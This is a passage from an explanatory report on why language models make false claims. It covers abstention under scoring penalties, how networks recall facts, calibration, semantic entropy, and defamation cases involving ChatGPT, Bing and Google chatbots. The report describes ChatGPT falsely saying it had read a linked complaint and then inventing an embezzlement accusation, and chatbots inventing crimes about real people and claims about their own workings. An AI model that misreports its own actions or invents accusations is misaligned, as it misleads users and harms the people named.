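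The researchers then used a program, instead of the models themselves, to decide which answers to keep. It discarded any answer for which the model's stated confidence fell below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the tests, this raised GPT-5-nano's average score under high penalties from −0.69 to almost exactly zero, on a scale where −1 is the worst possible. The model had been answering despite stating low confidence, much as the missing-check account would predict. The other nine models' scores also rose but stayed below zero, so their stated confidence wasn't reliable enough to prevent losses. The researchers point out that a model's stated confidence may also differ from whatever inside the network leads it to answer.

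A large rise in abstention can also mislead. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75 per cent, they abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average. When Moon added one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91 per cent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent lowered the rate by less than a percentage point, when it should have raised it. When forced to answer, the models were right on 35 to 61 per cent of the questions, so by abstaining on nine in ten they must have withheld many right answers.

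The models misjudged their chances of being right, but they also failed to act on those chances when told them. Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them how likely it was to be right, stated the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.04. Comparing 80 per cent with 90 per cent is easy, but the comparison did not determine whether these models answered. Larger models may do better, as the four in the *Nature* test did to some extent.

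Training models on the rule has been difficult. Wu and colleagues tried to train a single model with many different thresholds, but its rate of invented answers stayed largely the same whichever threshold they set, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026). Mohamadi and colleagues argued that one model may not have the capacity to suit every penalty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of being right. On this evidence, changing the scores would remove a reason to guess, but a model would still need to learn when it is guessing.

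### How GPT-2 recalls a fact

Scoring rules treat the network as a sealed box. Researchers have opened GPT-2 and traced how it completes a sentence about a named subject.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how the largest GPT-2 completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", which made the model lose the answer. Then they restored the network's original activity at one place at a time to see which places brought "Seattle" back. Restoring activity had the largest effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, mainly through the feed-forward parts, and in the late layers at the end of the sentence, where attention mattered more.

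They concluded that the middle feed-forward layers act as a store of facts about the subject. By changing the weights of a single one of these layers, they could make GPT-2 give a new, false answer that also carried over to reworded questions. (Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where a fact seems to be stored is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit, so the store may be less tidy than this suggests.)

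In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) cut connections between tokens at different layers to find the order of the steps in recalling a fact. When the model is given "Beats Music is owned by", its early layers gather many facts related to Beats Music at the last token of the name. Attention then carries the relation, "owned by", to the end of the prompt. In later layers, attention selects one of the gathered facts that fits the relation, and the model writes "Apple".

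This could explain some of GPT-2's odd answers to Natural Questions, such as naming Janet Yellen as the person who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve. Early layers may have gathered names connected with the Federal Reserve, including Yellen's. With a weak grasp of the relation "appoints", the model may then have output the name most strongly associated with the Federal Reserve. Nobody has traced how GPT-2 produced that answer, so this is only a guess.

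If a subject never appeared in GPT-2's training text, the early layers retrieve little information about it, but the rest of the process runs as usual instead of stopping. A date is still the likely continuation of "was born on", so the model writes one. In the training text, "I don't know" would hardly ever have followed those words.

### Familiar names in newer models

Some post-trained models process a name differently when they can't recall facts about it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into separate patterns called features. They gave the models the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. Some features were active when the model could recall facts about a name, and others when it couldn't.

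When they then artificially turned up the "known" feature, the chat version of Gemma stopped declining questions about unfamiliar names and invented answers instead. When they turned up the "unknown" feature, it declined questions about famous names that it could normally answer. The "unknown" feature also weakened the last step in Geva and colleagues' account, in which attention carries facts about the subject to the end of the question.

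The researchers found these features using the base model, yet the features also controlled refusals in the chat model. The base model apparently already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training connected that distinction to refusing. If GPT-3 had a similar distinction, it may have made little use of it. That would fit the missing-check account, but nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the model to find out.

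Anthropic's 2025 study, which also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, found that a group of features active by default leads the model to decline questions. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which switch the refusal off. Claude answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they artificially activated the "known entity" features for Batkin, Claude answered with a sport.

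The same thing can happen without any interference. The researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave the title of a famous 2012 paper on image recognition, which Karpathy did not write. It declined to answer when they asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, who is less well known. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, so Claude produced the most plausible title it could, although it couldn't recall a paper he wrote.

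So Claude did have a kind of check before it answered. But the check tested whether the name was familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows the particular fact. That may be why GPT-4o still invented so many references on binge eating disorder. A model can know a topic well but know hardly any of the papers about it, and a check for familiarity with the topic would not stop it from inventing references.

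## Which false claims have the models made about real people, and how do they arise?

Many of the false claims that models make about real people are harmless, such as when Claude credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023) reported that a journalist had contacted Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, because ChatGPT suggested her as a source. ChatGPT had also invented the title, date and quotations of a relevant article.

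The false claims that reach lawyers are accusations of crime or misconduct. These cases don't measure how often the models make false claims about people, because few people complain about false praise and most never see what a chatbot writes about them. But in several cases the question and the answer survive, which gives some idea of how the accusations arose.

### Fiction and assertion

One of the samples that OpenAI published with GPT-2 began with a sentence, made up by a person, about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting from an Abercrombie & Fitch shop in Hollywood. GPT-2 continued it as a news story, adding that security guards escorted Cyrus out of the shop and describing what she was wearing.

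This accusation came from the prompt. GPT-2 continued the false opening in a suitable style, as it did with the unicorn prompt, so the sample is prompted fiction. Anyone who copied the text without explaining its origin would still have been spreading a false news report about a real person, and OpenAI listed misleading news articles among the model's possible misuses.

When Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 who was president of the United States in 1700, it answered William Penn. That answer is a false claim rather than fiction because Lacker had asked for a fact. A model's fiction and its false answers can read exactly alike, so only the user's request distinguishes them. The best-known false accusations date from after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, probably because large numbers of people then began asking a language model about each other.

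### Five examples, with quotations

In late March 2023, Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, was studying who is responsible when a chatbot makes a false claim. He asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools and requested "at least five examples, together with quotes from relevant newspaper articles".

The fourth of ChatGPT's five examples concerned Jonathan Turley, a law professor and frequent media commentator. *Defamed by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2023) reproduces the answer. According to ChatGPT, a former student at Georgetown University had accused Turley of making sexual comments and trying to touch her on a law school trip to Alaska. ChatGPT quoted a *Washington Post* article dated 21 March 2018.

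Turley teaches at George Washington University and has never taught at Georgetown. He has never taken students on a trip, and nobody had accused him of harassment. The Post could not find the article, but it did find one from four days later in which Turley talked about a former student, the lawyer Michael Avenatti. ChatGPT may have drawn on something like that story, but the real and invented articles have little in common beyond Turley, the newspaper and the month.

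Neither Turley nor the Post identified the model that answered Volokh. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 for free users and offered GPT-4 to subscribers.

Volokh found that three of the five examples appeared to be false. His request probably contributed, because it assumed that at least five cases existed and that newspapers had written quotable articles about them. A model that could recall only two cases had to return a short list or make up the rest. Post-training that rewards following instructions and gives no credit for missing items would favour the full list.

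Some prompts go further and presuppose that a particular person is guilty. A reader who commented on Turley's column reported asking ChatGPT to explain the harassment claims against him. It described a lawsuit by a former paralegal at George Washington University, Turley's denial and a university investigation. This time ChatGPT named Turley's employer correctly, but the accuser and the events had changed. If the reader's account is accurate, ChatGPT was making up a new story to fit each question rather than repeating a stored falsehood about Turley.

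Another reader asked which member of Congress had beaten another in the Capitol, expecting to hear about the attack on Senator Charles Sumner before the Civil War. ChatGPT named two present-day congressmen, Louie Gohmert and Al Green, and wrote that a fight between them had been widely reported, "although there is no evidence of an actual physical altercation". When the reader asked for sources, it supplied four news articles, and the reader found that none of the pages existed. Both accounts are unverified blog comments, but if the second is genuine, ChatGPT gave an answer while also stating a good reason to withdraw it.

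The Post repeated Volokh's prompt on 4 and 5 April 2023. The free version of ChatGPT declined to answer, citing its content policy. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could search the web, repeated the false claim about Turley. Its sources included a *USA Today* column in which Turley explained that the claim was false.

Bing's error is better evidence than ChatGPT's that missing self-checking explains false claims. We don't know what ChatGPT's network contained about Turley's career, but Bing cited a column that contradicted its answer. If the search passed the column's text to GPT-4, the model had the information it needed to correct the answer and did not use it.

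### The whistleblower and the bribes

Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire near Melbourne, was once chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. In 2005 he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials, and he reported it. Wilding (2024) noted that the Supreme Court of Victoria had commended his courage.

When people asked ChatGPT about Hood's part in the scandal, it falsely described him as one of the offenders. *Can a ‘bot’ be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (Sands, 2023) reported that the answers included claims that he had pleaded guilty to bribery and gone to prison. The exact questions and the model are unknown.

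ChatGPT linked Hood to the right scandal but misstated his role in it. In The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*, Hood said it would produce five or six paragraphs, some correct in every name, date and place, and then add that he had spent 30 months in jail.

As with GPT-2's answer about Janet Yellen, the network may have recalled what is associated with a name but not how. Hood's name would have appeared in many articles alongside words such as "bribery", "charged" and "guilty", but each article may have used only a few words to identify him as the person who reported the crime. Most people named in reports of a bribery trial are also defendants, so a network that had only weakly learned Hood's role would tend to describe him as one. Nobody has traced the answer through the network, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

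Whether a check could have caught the error depends on what the model had stored about Hood. If it would have named him when asked who exposed the bribery, it had enough information to reject its own account. If it had stored only that he was involved, checking would probably have produced the same answer.

A model can also make false claims by merging two people who share a name. In 2023 Jeffery Battle, an American aerospace instructor, sued Microsoft over a Bing summary that combined his career with the 18-year prison sentence of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration without deciding whether the summary was defamatory.

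Errors like this are hard to catch by checking one statement at a time. Each part of Bing's summary was true of somebody, so a search for either part would have found a reliable page to support it. Catching the error would have required checking whether the pages were about the same man.

### A complaint that ChatGPT could not open

The fullest record of an invented accusation comes from the American radio host Mark Walters's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) is one side's account, but it draws on chat logs and sworn testimony. It identifies the model as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

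On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation, sued the attorney general of Washington State. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who sat on the foundation's board, wanted ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. He first pasted in sections of the text, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately.

Riehl then opened a new conversation and gave ChatGPT only a link to the complaint. It replied correctly that it had no access to the internet and couldn't read documents. When he entered the link again with no other text, ChatGPT apologised, wrote that it had reviewed the document, and described a case about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. Riehl asked whether it could read the link, and it replied that it could, this time naming Mark Walters as the embezzler.

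Walters was a friend of Riehl's and a semi-official spokesman for the foundation. He had never been its treasurer, and the real complaint did not involve him. But ChatGPT then supplied a paragraph about him, supposedly from the complaint, and a case number from an unrelated lawsuit. When Riehl asked why the answer had nothing to do with the document, ChatGPT replied that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint against Walters.

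The only information ChatGPT had about the complaint was its web address, which contained the foundation's initials and the word "complaint". Walters's name probably came up because it often appears with the foundation's in published text. Each answer built on the one before. Once ChatGPT had written that it had reviewed the document, a summary was the natural continuation, and once it had mentioned an embezzling treasurer, so was a name for the treasurer.

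This case supports the missing-check account better than most, because ChatGPT had written earlier in the same conversation that it couldn't open links, and every later reply contradicted that statement. However, the first refusal may not have come from a check of what the model could do. Developers often train chatbots to decline requests to open web pages, and GPT-3.5's refusal may have been a learned reply that a slightly different prompt no longer triggered.

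Riehl and Walters entered the same words into ChatGPT the next day, and it did not repeat the accusation. OpenAI cited this as evidence that the error was fleeting. But two attempts reveal little about a program that draws its tokens at random. If a false claim appeared in one answer in 200, two attempts would fail to produce it 99 per cent of the time, yet about 50 of 10,000 people asking the same question would see it. The person the claim was about might never be able to reproduce it.

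### Little-known people

Turley, Hood and Walters were all public figures of some kind, but Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway. He asked ChatGPT only "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" The Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) published the reply in a complaint on his behalf, without identifying the model or the date.

ChatGPT replied with a false account in which Holmen had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to kill the third. In this account, the boys were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and Holmen was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime.

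Holmen does come from Trondheim and have three sons, as the story said, and noyb described the age gap in the story as "eerily similar" to the real one. ChatGPT might have picked these facts up from a web page in its training text, or it might have got them right by chance. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, and having three children is not unusual. A story with several correct details is also much more likely to lead to a complaint than one with none, so we should expect some coincidences among the cases that become known. Only OpenAI can search its training text for Holmen's name.

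Holmen's question did not presuppose guilt, so it does not explain why the model invented a crime. News reports usually name private people because something has gone wrong, such as an accident or a killing. If a network has learned nothing about a name except that it is Norwegian, and begins to answer anyway, a crime story is one of the more likely continuations. The opening about a tragic event then made the murders, the shocked community and the long prison sentence more probable. Ideally, a check for whether a name is familiar, like the one in Claude, would have stopped the model from answering.

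Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) measured how accuracy depends on how well known a person is. For *FActScore*, they had models write biographies of people with Wikipedia pages and split each biography into short statements containing one fact each. Human annotators then compared the statements with Wikipedia. A biography's score is

supported statements / all statements

and a model's score is the average over the biographies it wrote, leaving out those it declined to write. A late, post-trained version of GPT-3 scored 42 per cent and ChatGPT scored 58. Perplexity AI, a commercial system that searches the web before answering, scored 71.

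Wikipedia supported 80 per cent of the statements in ChatGPT's biographies of the best-known people, but only 16 per cent in those of the least-known. Statements near the end of a biography were also less reliable than those near the beginning. This could be because early errors led to later ones, or because the model began with the facts it had learned best.

The scores don't measure how often ChatGPT makes accusations, because a wrong birthplace counts as much as an invented conviction. Some unsupported statements may be true but missing from Wikipedia. Unlike Holmen, even the most obscure people in the study had a Wikipedia page, so the study can't show how ChatGPT handles people who barely appear in its training data. It may decline to answer about them more often, or it may have even fewer facts to constrain its guesses.

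On 20 March 2025, noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. The complaint was not a defamation claim, and under this rule noyb did not have to show that anyone had believed the story. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and retrain the model to give accurate answers about Holmen, and suggested a fine.

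noyb also argued that Norway should handle the case itself, because OpenAI's Irish office had no real control over the model. It did not get its way, and the Irish regulator had taken the lead by June 2025. A year and eight months after filing, noyb still listed the complaint as pending.

### Blocking a name

Correcting one false claim in a language model is difficult. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, told Sands that the model's knowledge consists of huge lists of numbers, with no entry for Hood that an engineer could look up and change. Researchers have edited single facts in GPT-2, but the model that invented a lawsuit about Turley could presumably have invented another even if the first were edited out. Deleting Holmen's conversation would remove the record of the story but leave the parameters that produced it unchanged.

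OpenAI responded, at least for some people, by blocking their names. A December 2024 article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, covers the practice. If ChatGPT's reply contained one of these names, a fixed filter outside the model cut it off and showed an error message. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, listed six names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, Guido Scorza and David Mayer.

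Hood's name was probably the first that OpenAI filtered. He told The Courier that OpenAI corrected his role in a newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error when asked about him. This suggests the filter was a stopgap for a model that OpenAI couldn't easily correct. Wilding also reported that "ChatGPT 4.0" no longer gave the false account, but the report doesn't show whether GPT-4 recalled the scandal more accurately or OpenAI had trained it on this particular fact.

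A name filter blocks a name whether or not the claim about the person is true. It stopped ChatGPT from calling Hood a criminal, but also from calling him a whistleblower, and it would have blocked answers about any other Brian Hood. In a report in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI explained that a tool had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. The company fixed that within days, but the other names still ended the conversation.

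According to Willison, the filter applied only to the ChatGPT apps. Outside developers who used the same models through OpenAI's API still received the names, along with any false claims about those people. The filter also protected only the few people on the list, and someone like Holmen has no reason to ask to be added until a false story has appeared. Being filtered can also harm a public commentator. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complained that the program had first defamed him and then erased him.

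### What a claimant must prove

Defamation law protects people's reputations against false statements. The details vary from place to place, but in Delaware, where many large American companies have their legal home, a claimant has to establish five things:

1. The statement is defamatory, meaning that it would damage a person's reputation.
2. The defendant published it to at least one other person.
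3. It refers to the claimant.
4. That other person would understand it as defamatory.
5. It caused injury.

American public figures must also prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, even if the defendant bore them no ill will.

Chatbots make publication and malice especially hard to prove. Copies of a newspaper survive, but a chatbot may write an accusation once, for one reader. This was among the problems that Wilding saw in Hood's case. Hood had sent OpenAI a formal notice, which it first ignored and then answered by pointing to its warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes. He gave up in February 2024, and told The Courier that the cost of going to court was a huge factor. (Willison wrote that Hood had settled with OpenAI, but Hood's own account mentions no settlement.)

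Malice is difficult to prove because it is a state of mind, and nobody at the company writes the sentence or reads it before the user does. The claimant has to show what the responsible people at the company knew. Even if researchers found a signal inside the network that marked a claim as false, that alone would not prove malice.

Walters failed on every main point. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the undisputed evidence allows only one result. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the order at length. It gave three grounds:

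- **No defamatory meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI had warned him repeatedly about errors, he had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and the complaint was newer than the model's training text. Riehl himself did not believe it.
- **No fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. Releasing a model that is known to make mistakes is not negligent in itself, the court held, since otherwise nobody could offer one at all. Walters was also a public figure, and OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors ruled out actual malice.
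- **No damages.** Walters conceded that the answer had not harmed him. He couldn't claim punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The first ground depends heavily on who the reader was. Riehl had the real complaint, knew Walters well, and, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), found within an hour and a half that the summary was false. An employer looking up a job applicant would have none of these advantages, and in the study by Zhou and colleagues people often accepted wrong answers as right. Goldman, a law professor who thought the suit should never have been brought, pointed out that if warnings alone are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind have little chance of succeeding.

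A later ruling is more favorable to claimants, although it concerns Google's models, not OpenAI's. Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements from its AI products. They included accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record, participation in the attack on the US Capitol, and abuse of an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Google did not argue that any of the statements was true, but it asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence. Judge Adams (2026) refused that request in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026.

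| | Walters v. OpenAI | Starbuck v. Google |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the case | After the evidence was in | Before any evidence |
| Readers | One, who did not believe it | Several people, and perhaps 2.8 million, by Starbuck's account |
| Warnings to users | Shown to the reader | Not yet in evidence |
| Notice to the company | None before the lawsuit | Several complaints, by Starbuck's account |
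| Harm | None, as Walters conceded | Emotional distress, by Starbuck's account |

Starbuck's warnings to Google may matter most. He had complained publicly to the company and its executives in December 2023 and February 2024, after its earlier chatbot, Bard, made false statements about him. He then wrote to the company on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first statement in the lawsuit, which dates from 14 August. Adams accepted that it could support a finding of actual malice if the right people at Google knew about the false claims, could have acted and did nothing.

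This offers a way around the problem that nobody reads a chatbot's answers in advance. A company can't know about every false claim its model might make, but it can know about those that people report. OpenAI's filters suggest that a developer can respond to a report by blocking the person's name, though this is a crude remedy. The ruling could therefore encourage companies to block more names, which would also suppress true statements about those people.

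Adams also declined to follow the Georgia ruling on two points. Delaware law doesn't require that the reader believed the statement, and the court could not yet weigh Google's warnings because it had no evidence of their wording or of who had seen them.

The least convincing part of Starbuck's case comes from the chatbot's own output. It supposedly told him that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against people like him. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a chatbot he accused of making things up. Adams replied that at this stage she had to accept anything possible, including that the chatbot could examine its own design.

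It is possible, but other chatbots' statements about themselves give little reason to believe it. ChatGPT told Steven Schwartz that it had double-checked a case in databases it couldn't open, and Claude described a method of addition that it hadn't used. Unless Google had given its chatbot access to usage records, the chatbot probably also made up the figure of 2,843,917. The accusations varied, which looks more like repeated guessing than a planned smear, although the ruling does not give the prompts that produced them.

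The ruling also did not settle whether an AI company can be liable for defamation. Adams took no position on whether Starbuck would win. Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that a chatbot's output can be defamatory, and it did not rely on Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. In 2023 experts told the Post that it was unclear whether that law covered chatbots. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with Volokh recorded six days after the ruling, took the view that the law does not cover them. It also described Delaware's rules for letting a case begin as unusually permissive.

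Starbuck had previously sued Meta over a chatbot's claim that he took part in the Capitol attack, but he later dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026). He can now demand internal documents from Google and question its employees. To win his suit against Google, he will need clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for its AI knew the claims were false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

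## Do the models carry any signal that they are wrong?

If missing self-checking explains these errors, a model that gives a wrong answer has enough information to catch the error but doesn't use it. The easiest signal to examine is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, which might be lower when the answer is wrong.

### How sure GPT-2 and GPT-4 were

GPT-2's probabilities carried information about whether its answers were correct. Radford and colleagues ranked its answers to Natural Questions by probability and found that 63.1 per cent of the most probable 1 per cent were correct, compared with 4.1 per cent overall. A program that printed only those answers, and "I don't know" for the rest, would have made GPT-2 far more reliable without changing the network.

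The probabilities were less useful for telling which confident answers were right. GPT-2 gave a probability of 52.3 per cent to the wrong answer that Montana lies on its own western boundary, but only 48.3 per cent to the correct answer that Andrew Johnson was the first president to be impeached. Its 30 most confident answers had an average probability of 59 per cent, and 22 of them (73 per cent) were right. The probabilities may therefore have been a little low, though 30 answers are too few to be sure.

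For GPT-4, OpenAI summarised calibration in one number, the expected calibration error. OpenAI gave no formula, but Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, describe a common version. They sort a model's predictions by confidence and split them into ten groups of equal size. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence c and the share of correct predictions a, and then they average the gaps:

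ECE = (|c₁ − a₁| + |c₂ − a₂| + … + |c₁₀ − a₁₀|) / 10

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, and we split the answers by confidence into two equal groups instead of ten. In the more confident group, the model's average confidence is 0.90 but 80 of the 100 answers are right, a gap of 0.10. In the other group, its average confidence is 0.60 and 58 answers are right, a gap of 0.02. The calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.06.

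OpenAI reported that GPT-4's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points after it.

These figures come from part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and may not carry over to other kinds of question. The model only had to divide its confidence among four options, one of which was correct, whereas a chatbot asked for a reference has to produce the title itself. OpenAI also counted the model's confidence in all four options. Most wrong options are easy to dismiss, so including them may have made the error smaller.

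A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence helps identify its mistakes. On four-option questions, a model that gave every option 25 per cent would be perfectly calibrated, because a quarter of the options are right, but its confidence would be the same whether its answer was right or wrong. The GPT-4 base model clearly didn't do this, since it got 86.4 per cent of MMLU right.

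GPT-3.5 was much worse calibrated than GPT-4 on at least one test. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the two on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55 per cent of the time at that level of confidence. The signal was apparently weak in the model that probably invented the cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, although answering multiple-choice medical questions is very different from legal research.

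### Why post-training makes models overconfident

Next-token prediction tends to keep a model calibrated, but under reinforcement learning a model can get a higher reward by putting nearly all its probability on the answer most likely to score well.

Later work on other models shows the same difference. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that training on example answers kept confidence reliable, while several kinds of reinforcement learning produced overconfidence. For Qwen3-4B, training on examples cut the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034. One of the reinforcement learning methods was PPO, which is also how OpenAI labelled the finished GPT-4 on its calibration chart. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the overconfidence to training on people's preferences, which teaches a model to concentrate on one preferred reply. The model then does the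 same on questions where several answers are plausible.

Post-training may distort the signal without destroying it. Kadavath and colleagues found that the confidence of post-trained models from Anthropic looked badly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which evens out the probabilities, largely fixed this on three different tests. On a question with two options, that setting turns a confidence of 99 per cent into 86 and one of 90 per cent into 71. The answers stay in the same order of confidence, so only the scale had been wrong. OpenAI did not report trying this on GPT-4.

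But some of the ranking can be lost when a model gives many answers the same confidence. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o gave a raw confidence of 1.0 on 22.7 per cent of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did so on 45.7 per cent. Rescaling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones within such a group. It still brought GPT-4o's calibration error below 5 per cent on every test, so the model's confidence on the remaining questions must have been informative.

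### Asking a model to judge its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues looked for a signal that would also work for open questions. They had Anthropic's base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, answer questions in trivia, arithmetic, programming and other subjects. They then showed the model each question with the answer it had given and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They used the probability the model assigned to "(A)" as its score for the answer.

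The scores were reasonably calibrated when the prompt included 20 worked examples of such judgments. Answers that the largest model scored above 50 per cent were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Without examples, most scores were close to 50 per cent and poorly calibrated. This suggests that the models held information about their errors but needed examples to express it, much as GPT-3 began to reject nonsense questions once a prompt showed it how.

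The models were worse at judging their own answers than other models' answers. Answers from smaller models were easier for every model to classify. This makes sense, because a model's own wrong answers are ones it gave enough probability to generate. When the same network judges those answers, it will repeat many of the errors it made in writing them.

In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained the models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. For training data, they had each model answer every question 30 times and counted the right answers. The table shows the AUROC, a measure of how well the largest model's predictions separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't. A score of 1 means that every answerable question ranked above every unanswerable one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

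| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Guessing the last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing short programs | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A model trained only to spot trivia questions it couldn't answer could also spot most of the sums it couldn't do. But it may have relied on the length of the numbers, since long sums are harder than short ones for every model. Number length can help a model decide when to decline a sum, but not find which digit is wrong.

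### Disagreement between repeated answers

A model that has stored a fact should give the same answer every time, while one that is guessing should give different answers on different runs. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues turned this into a measure. They sampled ten answers to each question and had a program group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They then calculated the entropy of the groups:

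semantic entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, and so on. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and about 1.03 if they split into groups of five, three and two.

Meta's Llama 2 gave several different functions for the protein STARD10, from regulating cell movement to regulating the exchange of genetic material. The entropy of these answers was high, and the original answer was wrong. The measure also gives false alarms. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1 October 1998 and sometimes as 1998, the program counted these as different answers.

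Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning, detected errors better than asking the model whether its answer was true. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for asking the model, using Kadavath and colleagues' method with examples.

Farquhar and colleagues also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else about them online, and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. This is good evidence for the first prediction of the missing-check account, and it concerns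 false claims about real people, which have led to lawsuits.

Checking for disagreement between a model's answers can't detect an error that the model repeats consistently. GPT-3 might say ten times out of ten that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The false harassment claims against Jonathan Turley changed from one prompt to the next, and the false embezzlement claim against Mark Walters did not reappear when Riehl tried again, so the check would probably have flagged both. It might have missed the false claim that Brian Hood took part in the bribery, because several people seem to have received that claim.

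The missing-check account faces a further difficulty, because the disagreement appears only when someone compares ten runs, and no run has access to the other nine. To catch its own error this way, a model would need to represent, while writing one answer, how likely it was to have written another.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found evidence that base models come close to doing this. They sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. When a base model gave the same answer in 70 per cent of its samples, that answer was right about 70 per cent of the time. This held for nearly all the base models they tested, from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, when the models answered without written reasoning.

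Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training would correct a model that was regularly too sure of its most common answer. But the correction requires the model to adjust its first token, which it can do only if it can already estimate which answer it will end up giving. They tested this on base versions of Qwen2.5 by training a small add-on to predict the spread of the model's answers from the question alone. The better the add-on predicted the spread, the better calibrated the model was. So information about how much the model's answers are likely to disagree seems to be available, at least in an easily learned form, before the model writes anything.

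Post-trained models were often overconfident in the same tests. In one family based on Mistral 7B, calibration was still fairly good after training on example answers but not after further training on people's preferences. Written reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics, even in base models, presumably because a model can't estimate the result of a long calculation before doing it.

### GPT-4 rejects its own factors

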